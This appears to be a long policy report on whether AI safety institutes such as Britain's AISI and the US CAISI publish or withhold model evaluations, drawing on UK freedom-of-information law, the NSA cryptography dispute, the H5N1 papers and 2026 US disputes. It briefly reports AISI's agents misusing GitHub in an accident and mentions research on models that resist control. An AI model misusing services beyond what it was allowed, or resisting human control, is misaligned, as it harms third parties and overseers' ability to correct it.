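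Congress left room for nuclear data to be published. *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* includes a commitment to the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" that science needs. Officials must keep reviewing which data they can publish without undue risk, according to Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2162*. But the data stays secret until an official decides to release it. Chemistry and biology have no such rule, so an agency has to classify a finding in those fields to keep it secret.

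### The British rules

Under the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, anyone can ask a British public body for information it holds. AISI is part of the government, so people can ask for its test results. The Act has two main security exemptions, and which one applies can depend on who AISI's partner was.

Section 23 exempts information that came directly or indirectly from a listed security body, or that relates to one. The list includes GCHQ, and therefore the NCSC. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, says in its guidance, *Section 23*, that a department using this exemption does not have to show that disclosure would cause harm, or to consider the public interest. The main limit is that the department should separate out material with only a remote connection to the security body. In a case about a drone strike in Syria, a tribunal found that officials could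 separate some of the legal advice in this way, but other exemptions kept it secret.

Dstl and the Home Office are not on the list. Their information may fall under section 24, which protects national security, but the department must show that secrecy is reasonably necessary and then weigh the possible harm against the public interest in disclosure. The ICO's *Section 24* describes a 2011 case in which Peter Burt sought a report on a visit by British officials to an American uranium plant. The tribunal accepted that someone might combine the report's technical details with other information to build a nuclear weapon. In another case, about airport searches, a tribunal found that even a low risk of an attack could justify secrecy because a successful attack on a plane would be so grave.

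The difference between the two sections could produce odd results. A fairly harmless cyber report might be completely exempt because the NCSC contributed to it, while a more dangerous chemistry report that Dstl helped write would need a public interest test. The chemistry report would probably stay secret too, but AISI would have to give better reasons.

Departments can also withhold AI evaluations without citing security. In June 2026 the ICO allowed the Home Office to withhold its evaluation of AI tools for processing asylum applications. The decision, ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), relied on exemptions for policy-making and for information given in confidence. AISI might use the confidence exemption to withhold what developers tell it.

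Complaining to the ICO can help get withheld information released. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) concerns a request for information about the 2024 general election that DSIT had refused on national security grounds. DSIT released some of the information while the ICO was investigating.

These exemptions let a department refuse a request, but they don't forbid it to publish. AISI can release exempt material if its partner agrees and no other law prevents it.

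### The NSA and the cryptographers

In the 1970s the NSA tried to limit what American academics published about cryptography, the science of secret codes. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, described the dispute while it was still going on. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) re-examined it using declassified NSA documents and interviews with people from both sides.

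In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie published the ideas that underlie modern cryptography. They had used no classified material, but the NSA regarded their technique as classified. Hellman had asked the agency's staff which subjects to avoid so that he could stay out of its way, but they would not tell him.

In July 1977 an NSA employee called Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's work. He warned that such papers might break arms export law, and gave only his home address. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that the agency was trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him. That October Hellman presented two students' papers for them, because Stanford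 would find it easier to defend a professor in court. The government took no action.

The Patent Office was more forceful. It ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or risk two years in prison, and gave him no reason. It also put a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler that three engineers in Seattle wanted to sell. It lifted both orders in 1978 after protests.

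The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, notice the weaknesses in their existing ones, and learn things that endangered American codes. Some American equipment had been in use since soon after the Second World War, so a single revealing paper could do damage for a long time. Hellman feared that companies and private citizens would come to depend on computers they had no way to protect. When Inman visited researchers in California, he found them working on a commercial problem that the NSA had not yet noticed.

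Inman first tried to get a law to restrict cryptography research, but it had no political support. A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel then rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary scheme:

1. The NSA decides which subjects it wants to review, after consulting the technical societies.
2. An author sends a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
3. The NSA returns it promptly and explains any changes it wants, as far as secrecy allows.
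4. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by five people, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal can still ignore the result.

Davida, a member of the group, voted against the scheme because he feared it would become compulsory. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It objected to two and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction, but it still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. The scheme ended after about a decade because the uses of cryptography had multiplied so much.

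Inman later said that people had taken up the new codes more slowly than he expected, so the NSA lost less intelligence than he had feared. He also came to share Hellman's concern about poorly protected companies. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that he regretted listening to his ego when he should have been working out what was right.

Wallerstein pointed out that cryptography was an unusual field. It had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject thoroughly. AI research is far too large for a similar scheme, but AI safety institutes publish few enough reports for their partners to review each one. The most useful features to copy would be the prompt answer, the explanation and the right of appeal.

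The NSA also worked more quietly to influence which cryptography research other agencies funded and to weaken the national encryption standard. It wanted the keys cut from 64 bits to 48, and compromised on 56 with IBM, which designed the standard. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise made it 256 times easier to try them all. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the NSA had tampered with the standard. The agency that issued the standard is now called NIST, and CAISI is part of it.

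### The bird flu papers

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu began with research the US government had paid for. The virus had devastated bird flocks, and health officials wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in people.

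In October 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, received both papers. After more than five weeks it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that members feared publishing instructions that were too easy to follow, and that one of them, Michael Osterholm, repeatedly told colleagues that publication could not be undone.

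Supporters of publication feared that scientists tracking wild viruses would miss dangerous mutations if they didn't know what to look for. They also worried that countries such as Indonesia, where bird flu had ruined farmers, might stop sharing virus samples if Americans kept the findings to themselves. Those countries had only recently agreed to share them.

The journals held the papers back, although the board's advice was not binding, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals agreed in principle to remove details from the papers if the government found a way to share those details. But the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom of information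 laws made it impossible to set up such a system quickly. The board then had to choose between full publication and none.

In February 2012, Fouchier and Kawaoka explained to a closed meeting at the World Health Organization that the altered viruses were not necessarily lethal to the ferrets, which not everyone had understood. The meeting recommended full publication, and both then revised their papers. At the end of March, the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that the government accepted this advice on 20 April.

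NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the disagreement. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term, and that the data could help health officials track the virus and prepare vaccines. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly help an attacker, and doubted that existing surveillance was good enough to use the data. Osterholm complained afterwards that the presentations to the board had been one-sided. Critics also asked how freely members could vote, since the NIH managed the board and funded some of them.

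Several board members still thought restricted sharing would have been best. An AI safety institute is more likely to have that option if it builds the secure channel and decides who may use it before it has a dangerous finding to send. It should also look for possible hazards when it plans a test. On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the US government adopted a policy of looking for hazards at the planning stage in the biology research it funds. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, objected that the policy did not require review by people with no stake in the research.

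### What the institutes publish

AISI's promises about openness have become more cautious. In the institute's founding paper in 2023, DSIT promised that it would "make its work available to the world", although the paper also referred to sharing findings "appropriately". A year later, when AISI had tested 16 models, Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that it could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. In its 2025 research agenda, the AI Security Institute went further and said it could not publish the full scope of its methods or even of its research objectives.

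The AI Security Institute (AISI) has been most open with its software. It released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 and dozens of ready-made tests that November. In June 2026 it added a guide to how it runs large evaluations, which it describes in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Most of this is safe to share because other testers can use the software with their own questions.

AISI also publishes summary scores and partial reports on models, such as OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of results. According to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, this was AISI's first public analysis of the trends, so until December 2025 outsiders had to use separate publications to judge whether the dangers were growing.

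The fullest findings go to people who can act on them: British policymakers, the US government, security partners and the developers. The developers sometimes publish part of what they learn. The AI Security Institute welcomed Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their work with it in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Such accounts can make useful details public, but a company has an interest in emphasising the weaknesses it has fixed.

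After its own accident in July 2026, AISI told GitHub, the site its agents had misused, before publishing its report. Security researchers usually do the same with software flaws, telling whoever can fix a problem before they tell the public.

CAISI has explained less about how it decides. In describing CAISI's work, NIST says that it produces reports, briefings and memos and works to make AI evaluations reproducible, but gives no rule for what the public may see. Even before the White House's 2026 restrictions, CAISI could report more easily on open-weight Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, than on unreleased American ones. With models that are already public, it has fewer commercial secrets to protect and no early access to lose. The public may therefore learn more about the Chinese models' weaknesses than about the American ones'.

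Withholding information can also reveal it. If AISI published chemistry scores for nine models and withheld them for the tenth, attackers would know which one to try. British departments have a similar problem with repeated freedom of information requests. If they answer "we hold nothing" for three years and then refuse to comment, they reveal that something has changed. The ICO lets them refuse to comment from the start when there is a real risk of this. AISI could likewise decide in advance which kinds of score it will publish for every model.

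### An invented example

The following invented example shows how AISI could divide one finding among three documents. Suppose an unreleased model that AISI is testing finds a previously unknown flaw in software that water companies use to control their pumps. The model succeeds in four of ten attempts, while the developer's previous model failed in all ten. The NCSC knows from an intercepted message that a foreign group is studying the same software.

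| Information | Public summary | Restricted annex | Classified report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Four successes in ten attempts, none for the previous model | Same | Same |
| Flaw | "A flaw in industrial software", until there is a patch | Full details, for the software's maker | Full details |
| Model | Named after its release | How its safeguards failed, for the developer | Same as the annex |
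| Test task | General description | Only what the developer needs to fix the safeguards | Full task |
| Foreign group | Nothing | A warning that the repair is urgent | The intercepted message and what it means |

The annex would need separate versions for the software's maker and the AI company. The maker doesn't need to know how the AI company's safeguards work, and the AI company shouldn't get the full task because it might train on it. The classified report would go to ministers and to cleared staff at AISI and the NCSC.

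AISI would send the annex first and publish the summary once the water companies had installed the patch. It could then name the software. It could also name the model after the model's release, and publish the task after retiring the test. Only the intercepted message would stay secret.

Including the number of attempts lets readers judge how strong the result is. If the two models were equally good and there were four successes in total, all four would come from the new model about 4% of the time. That makes an improvement likely but not certain.

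The public summary also has to agree with the classified report. If the classified report warns ministers that an attack is likely, a summary that calls the risk "limited" misleads people even if all its figures are correct. A cleared reviewer who had not worked on the test could read all three documents and confirm publicly that their conclusions match.

### How good are the arguments for openness?

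One argument for publishing is that outsiders can find mistakes. AISI's fraud study is a small example, because readers can check its claim about open-weight models against the published figures. In the 1970s Diffie and Hellman could see that the national encryption standard was weak, although their campaign failed to strengthen it. But experts can check some things without full publication. The meeting that cleared up the confusion about the ferrets was closed to the public, but it helped because people outside the advisory board could question the researchers.

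Publication can also warn defenders. This argument is strongest for cyber attacks, because an organisation that reads about a new threat can install updates the same day. The NCSC used AISI's Mythos results to warn organisations, but there are no published figures on how many acted on the advice. Bird flu is a harder case, because the board's members disagreed about whether health officials could use the data. A defender often needs much less detail than a scientist who wants to repeat the work, so a summary may be enough.

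The evidence that openness builds trust is thin. The government said it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* partly to build trust, but offered no evidence that such reports do so. There is some evidence that secrecy can damage trust. Documents declassified decades later showed that Inman's denial about the encryption standard had been misleading at best, and anyone who remembers that has a reason to doubt similar assurances.

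### How good are the arguments for secrecy?

The main argument for secrecy is that it denies help to attackers. Corrigan-Gibbs notes that Hellman himself accepted that secret knowledge of codes was enormously useful to the Allies in the Second World War. Later cases support the argument less clearly. Inman's worst fears about published cryptography did not come true. No known attack has used the bird flu research either, but this proves little, because such attacks would be rare even if the papers made them easier.

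An institute can't take back a published result, so it has good reason to delay publication when the danger is uncertain and severe. This doesn't justify keeping results secret indefinitely. The case for delay is also weaker once a model is public, because attackers can put their own questions to it. Secrecy would then mainly protect the institute's knowledge of which questions work.

Partners may also share less information if they fear it will be published. In Burt's case, the tribunal accepted that the United States might stop cooperating with Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory if the Ministry of Defence released the report. This prediction was plausible because the information came from an American plant. Secrecy can damage cooperation too. In the bird flu dispute, withholding the data could have discouraged other countries from sharing virus samples.

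AISI and its partners could avoid some of these conflicts by agreeing before each test what a partner may object to and how quickly it must respond. Hellman wanted to know in advance which subjects worried the NSA, and might have been willing to avoid some of them, but the agency kept even the list secret.

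## What happened when governments restricted publication in 2026?

Three American disputes in 2026 were about who may read what the government and AI developers know about AI models. In June, according to unnamed sources, White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports. CAISI was publishing again by mid-July, mostly about Chinese models. In August the White House kept private the rules of its new voluntary review of frontier models. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but withheld the details. The review rules and the cryptographic details were still secret in early December.

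### What CAISI published before June

CAISI's best-known public reports compared Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025 it evaluated several DeepSeek models and, according to NIST, found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also examined how much the DeepSeek models censored their answers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promoted the report as proof that "American AI dominates".

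The second example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes it as the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed by then, though about eight months behind the leading American models.

A company choosing a model could learn from these CAISI reports that a cheap, downloadable one had security problems. The reports also gave officials and investors an estimate of how far China lagged that didn't come from the competing developers, although CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win.

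The public learned much less from CAISI about American models before their release. NIST's list of CAISI's output includes a report on a pre-deployment test run with AISI when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, but no comparable report since. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so most of its work was already unpublished before anyone ordered a pause.

### The reported order to pause

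On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside government.

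The Journal linked the directive to growing concern that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to leave dangerous details out of reports, but a weak reason to stop publishing them altogether. AISI had published Mythos's scores on hacking tests in April, and an attacker couldn't learn how to hack anything from those scores.

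The Journal's sources also described a dispute over responsibilities, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House may have wanted to settle who spoke for the government before CAISI published anything else about American models, but this is a guess, because no official has given a reason for the pause on the record. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the pause, telling the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

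### Questions from Congress

Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd supported the NSA's role in testing and wanted it to work alongside CAISI. He argued that published evaluations help researchers outside government and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, and he asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible".

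The letter contains no direct questions and sets no deadline, so officials could easily ignore it. Budd's evidence for the pause was the Journal article, so his letter does not independently confirm the pause. His office released the letter four days later under the title *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither Cairncross nor Kratsios appears to have answered publicly.

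In his letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna, a Democrat, asked for the "specific justifications" for blocking CAISI's reports and for removing its announcement of testing agreements. He also asked how the Commerce Department would respond to the security problems in Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He wanted answers by 1 September, but there is no public sign that he got any.

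### Has publication resumed?

CAISI has published since the Journal's report, at least on Chinese open-weight models. On 17 July, less than six weeks after the report, it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model made by the Beijing company Z.ai (CAISI, 2026). A joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI followed on 23 July. NIST's list also includes a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and two guidance documents, on measuring uplift and on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing.

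The White House did not finish the review framework until August, so CAISI had resumed publishing before the government carried out the order. Officials may have lifted the pause early, or it may never have applied to Chinese models, but the government has not explained which.

In November *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". This is wrong if it means all research, since the July reports are on NIST's website, but it may be right about reports devoted to new American models. The centre had by then changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which makes its output harder to follow.

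The July reports contain much that outsiders can use. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, on coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that Z.ai could not have trained on. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking. AISI found the same that month on its own set of isolated tasks, and the two results together are better evidence than either alone.

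CAISI also published hacking scores for American models, for comparison. On ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. The American models had their outer safeguards switched off. Officials let CAISI publish these scores five weeks after ordering the pause, which makes it less likely that they ordered it because they thought Mythos was too dangerous to discuss.

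Publication also lets readers notice discrepancies. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24%, not 21.4%. The difference is small and may come from a change in how the testers ran the model, but if the reports had been secret, readers might never have been able to ask about it.

The timing of the Kimi K3 assessment was useful too. The model's developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights by 27 July, and the institutes published four days before that date. They reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. Companies with small, poorly defended networks therefore had a few days' warning before anyone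 could download the model.

Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions and, "as appropriate", publish its findings. The 2025 DeepSeek report covered censorship, but the GLM-5.2 report omits it and covers general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards. Khanna was right to complain that propaganda findings were missing. The reason is unclear, and CAISI may simply have had too few staff to run those tests.

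### What NIST's new platform does not replace

*AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a separate public testing service that NIST announced on 27 July. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on data the developers have not seen. In the first three tasks, models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, not CAISI, runs the platform.

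The platform prevents the old problem of developers training on test data by keeping the data on NIST's machines. NIST (2026) promises developers scores they can compare with other models' scores on the same data. Anyone who accepts the rules can take part.

But the platform can't replace CAISI's reports. A model that reads microscope images well may or may not be able to break into a hospital's network, and the platform's first tasks don't test for that or for whether the model will help someone grow a pathogen. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer can withhold a model that would embarrass it, whereas CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it without needing Z.ai's help.

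### The review rules that the White House kept private

Order 14409 made the hacking benchmark and its threshold secret. It didn't do the same for the framework of rules for how developers and the government work together, but it didn't require the framework's publication either. Policymakers expected to read the framework. On 3 August, a White House official said it was complete but would not describe its contents or say who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials briefed a group of companies, and three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework.

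Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it or spoke to someone who was. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), citing Axios, reports that it applies only to closed models. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that a covered model must be state of the art and present a national security risk. It also cites a source at or near the briefing who said officials had not clearly defined either term. Companies would reportedly submit models that were almost ready for launch. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to them.

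That last rule could matter a lot, since companies often use a powerful model internally for weeks before selling it. With late submission, the government would test something close to what customers will get, but the developer would have little time to fix a serious fault.

#### The complaints

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry in the industry that firms might not volunteer for a review whose terms they had never seen. A small developer could not tell whether its next model would be covered, or how much it would cost to meet the security rules.

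Smaller and open-source developers also told Nolan or Nolan's sources that they feared losing sales if customers came to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

It is unclear how many companies were left out. Nolan's source said only a handful attended. The White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that several smaller companies attended alongside Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. These accounts do not name any of the firms that complained about being excluded.

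The critics who spoke openly were mostly policy experts. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to rules that were both secret and voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually opposes heavy regulation, thought a licensing system was emerging. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another think tank, thought a voluntary review that covered only closed models would concentrate the uncertainty on a few companies. The small firms had almost the opposite worry, but both could be right, because the large developers would bear the delays and also get whatever prestige came with passing the review.

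#### The administration's reasons

The White House has barely defended its decision. It declined to comment to Axios and did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. The unnamed official who announced that the framework was complete said that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone", which asserts discretion more than it gives a reason. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the White House has also argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information.

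This argument is sound for the benchmark and the threshold, because a developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold. It may also apply to the names of the trusted partners, since a published list would show thieves which companies hold unreleased models. It doesn't explain why a company can't read the definition of a closed model, or the rules protecting its trade secrets, unless officials invite it to a meeting. Officials did not consider the framework's existence sensitive, since they told companies they would hold a public event to promote it.

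The administration also hasn't publicly explained why it limited the restrictions to closed models. TechCentral.ie's report suggests that the administration wanted to keep American open-weight developers competitive with Chinese ones. Trump had said the week before that he didn't want restrictions to put the country second to China, but he was speaking about AI security in general.

#### The lawsuit

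On 7 August, Protect Democracy, an American non-profit that brings cases against government secrecy, asked four agencies for the framework's text, legal basis, participants and terms. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, because new models were already going through the review.

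The government sent 132 pages by mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out almost everything. Marcus could learn little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The group's lawyer expected to agree a timetable for further documents.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

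On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies still moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change.

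The best outside evidence comes from Britain. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the NCSC, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but also saw no immediate threat. The NCSC is qualified to judge such a claim and has no commercial interest in it. However, its confirmation depended on what the Americans showed it, and the public doesn't know whether its mathematicians reproduced the result.

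People who cannot read the restricted research have to take its findings on trust. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that the price of Bitcoin fell sharply, although the Financial Times had learned that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard that banks and shops use online. Investors could not look up which algorithms were weak, so they had to guess. Publicly confirming that an algorithm was not broken also helps hostile mathematicians slightly, because they have one fewer algorithm to check for the weakness.

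#### The reported request to pause research

The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had gone further and asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) says the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. In their statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, so it is unclear whether they accepted the request, refused it or were still discussing it.

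The case for a pause is that organisations can't replace their cryptography as quickly as they install a software update. The algorithms are built into bank cards, satellites and industrial equipment, and some owners will need years to replace them. If the weak algorithms encrypt messages, replacing them won't protect old traffic that a spy has already recorded and could read later. Any further discovery made before the replacement is complete would add to the damage if it leaked.

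Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, accepts the need for care in disclosing weaknesses but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Goldwasser argues that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies' own account supports this, since two of them found weaknesses separately and a third probably could too. Defenders who stop looking may learn of the next weakness from an attack.

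How much a pause would help depends on how far behind the other researchers are. If a foreign laboratory is three years behind, a pause by Anthropic and OpenAI gives banks time to change their systems. If it is six months behind, most banks will still be exposed and will know less about their own weaknesses. The reported request would also have let research continue if the NSA was involved, which Goldwasser's argument does not address directly. The NSA would then learn of new weaknesses early while also working to break foreign codes, the same conflict of interest that damaged its relations with cryptographers in the 1970s.

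### How the three cases compare

| | CAISI's reports | Review framework | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Public reports on model reviews | The full text, including definitions and trusted partners | The methods and the names of the algorithms |
| Who decided | White House officials, reportedly including Cairncross | The White House | Anthropic and OpenAI, after telling the government |
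| Time limit | Reportedly until the order was in effect | None announced | None reported |
| Appeal | No known procedure | A lawsuit over public records | No known procedure |
| Who could still check | Other agencies; anyone, for open-weight models | Companies that officials briefed | US agencies and the NCSC |
| Known only from press reports | The order to pause and the reasons for it | The limit to closed models and most of the terms | The NSA's request to pause research |

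The secrecy is easiest to justify for the cryptographic methods, because an attacker could use them directly and nobody can repair the affected systems quickly. This was also the only case in which a foreign agency publicly vouched for a secret finding. CAISI could arrange the same for American models, since AISI already tests many of them.

Of the three, the framework is the hardest to justify keeping private, because companies are supposed to follow it. It is also the only one that outsiders have challenged in court, where a judge can make officials defend each deletion. A judge could not easily do the same for the cryptographic methods, because Anthropic and OpenAI are private companies and the American freedom of information law covers only records the government holds.

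## Do these partnerships change what the institutes study and whom they answer to?

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, some critics said it would neglect bias and other social harms. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was more worried that it would not scrutinise military uses of AI closely enough.

### The criticism and the government's reply

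Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes a move away from reliable and ethical AI and towards fighting security threats and crime. The timing encouraged this reading, because Britain and the United States had refused to sign an agreement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris AI summit days before the renaming (Computer Weekly, *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*).

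Khlaaf, who did not mention bias, took the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She warned that such models have security weaknesses and that adversaries can extract sensitive data from models trained on it. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would clear these systems before they were ready, and wanted their evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

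The government's fullest reply is a letter that Kyle (2025) sent to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, ten days after the renaming. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI. He also described Dstl's role more precisely than the press release had, saying that its scientists help AISI assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, that is, whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

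That is a different job from deciding whether the armed forces can rely on a model, so Khlaaf seems to have misread the partnership's main purpose. Her warning still matters if ministers treat AISI's tests as reassurance about military use. A model that gives terrorists no help could still leak secrets or mislead a commander. There is no public sign that AISI has assessed a model for the British armed forces.

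Her demand for distance from industry is harder for the government to meet, because AISI needs the developers' consent to test their models. People also move between government and industry. In a September 2026 letter to the AI minister, published by the House of Commons, Onwurah complained that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic. Clifford had been the prime minister's AI adviser and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop ARIA's commercial information from reaching Anthropic. ARIA is separate from AISI, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the two to plan research together.

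### AISI's research before and after the renaming

Kyle told Parliament that the institute had "always focussed on" weapons, cyber attacks and crime. This was only partly true. In AISI's founding paper, DSIT set four priorities for early tests: misuse, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. DSIT expected the list to grow.

| Subject | Plan in 2023 | After February 2025 |
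|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | A priority | Still a priority, with closer security partnerships |
| Other crime | Barely mentioned | A separate team with the Home Office |
| Loss of control | A priority | Still a priority, with more research |
| Persuasion | Included under both misuse and societal impacts | Still studied |
| Bias and discrimination | Included under societal impacts | Excluded |

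One of AISI's first case studies, in 2024, examined whether language models gave biased career advice. But most of the test results it published before the renaming concerned hacking, biology, chemistry, autonomous agents and safeguards. So when AISI gave up its work on bias in 2025, it lost a small area of research that it might otherwise have expanded.

The loss would matter less if, as Kyle implied, another body had taken over the work. His department no longer exists, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a patchy system with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. The committee of MPs and peers credits the government with important steps on national security. It also heard evidence of AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black people, and of AI that marked workers for discipline without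 reasonable cause.

A minister told a UK parliamentary committee that AISI shares its understanding of models with Ofcom, the communications regulator, according to the transcript. The minister's department also argued that organisations using AI remain accountable for discriminatory results. But a council or a small employer can't examine a model as thoroughly as AISI can before its release. If AISI doesn't check for bias then, the bias may not be discovered until it has harmed people.

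AISI has, however, continued to work on loss of control. Kyle's letter kept risks "from the models themselves" in its remit, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, listed autonomous systems among its subjects in October 2025. In March 2025, a month after the renaming, AISI launched a Challenge Fund, which techUK (2025) reports supports research into whether people can keep control of AI systems. AISI's directors centred their November 2026 letter to the prime minister on the same danger. Dstl and the Home Office have no special expertise in models that resist control, so AISI's continued work on the subject shows that its partnerships with them have not displaced everything else.

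AISI also kept studying persuasion. In 2025 its researchers and university colleagues published experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political questions with AI models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, also covered people's use of AI for emotional support. AISI did abandon its work on bias, but the claim that it abandoned social harms is too broad.

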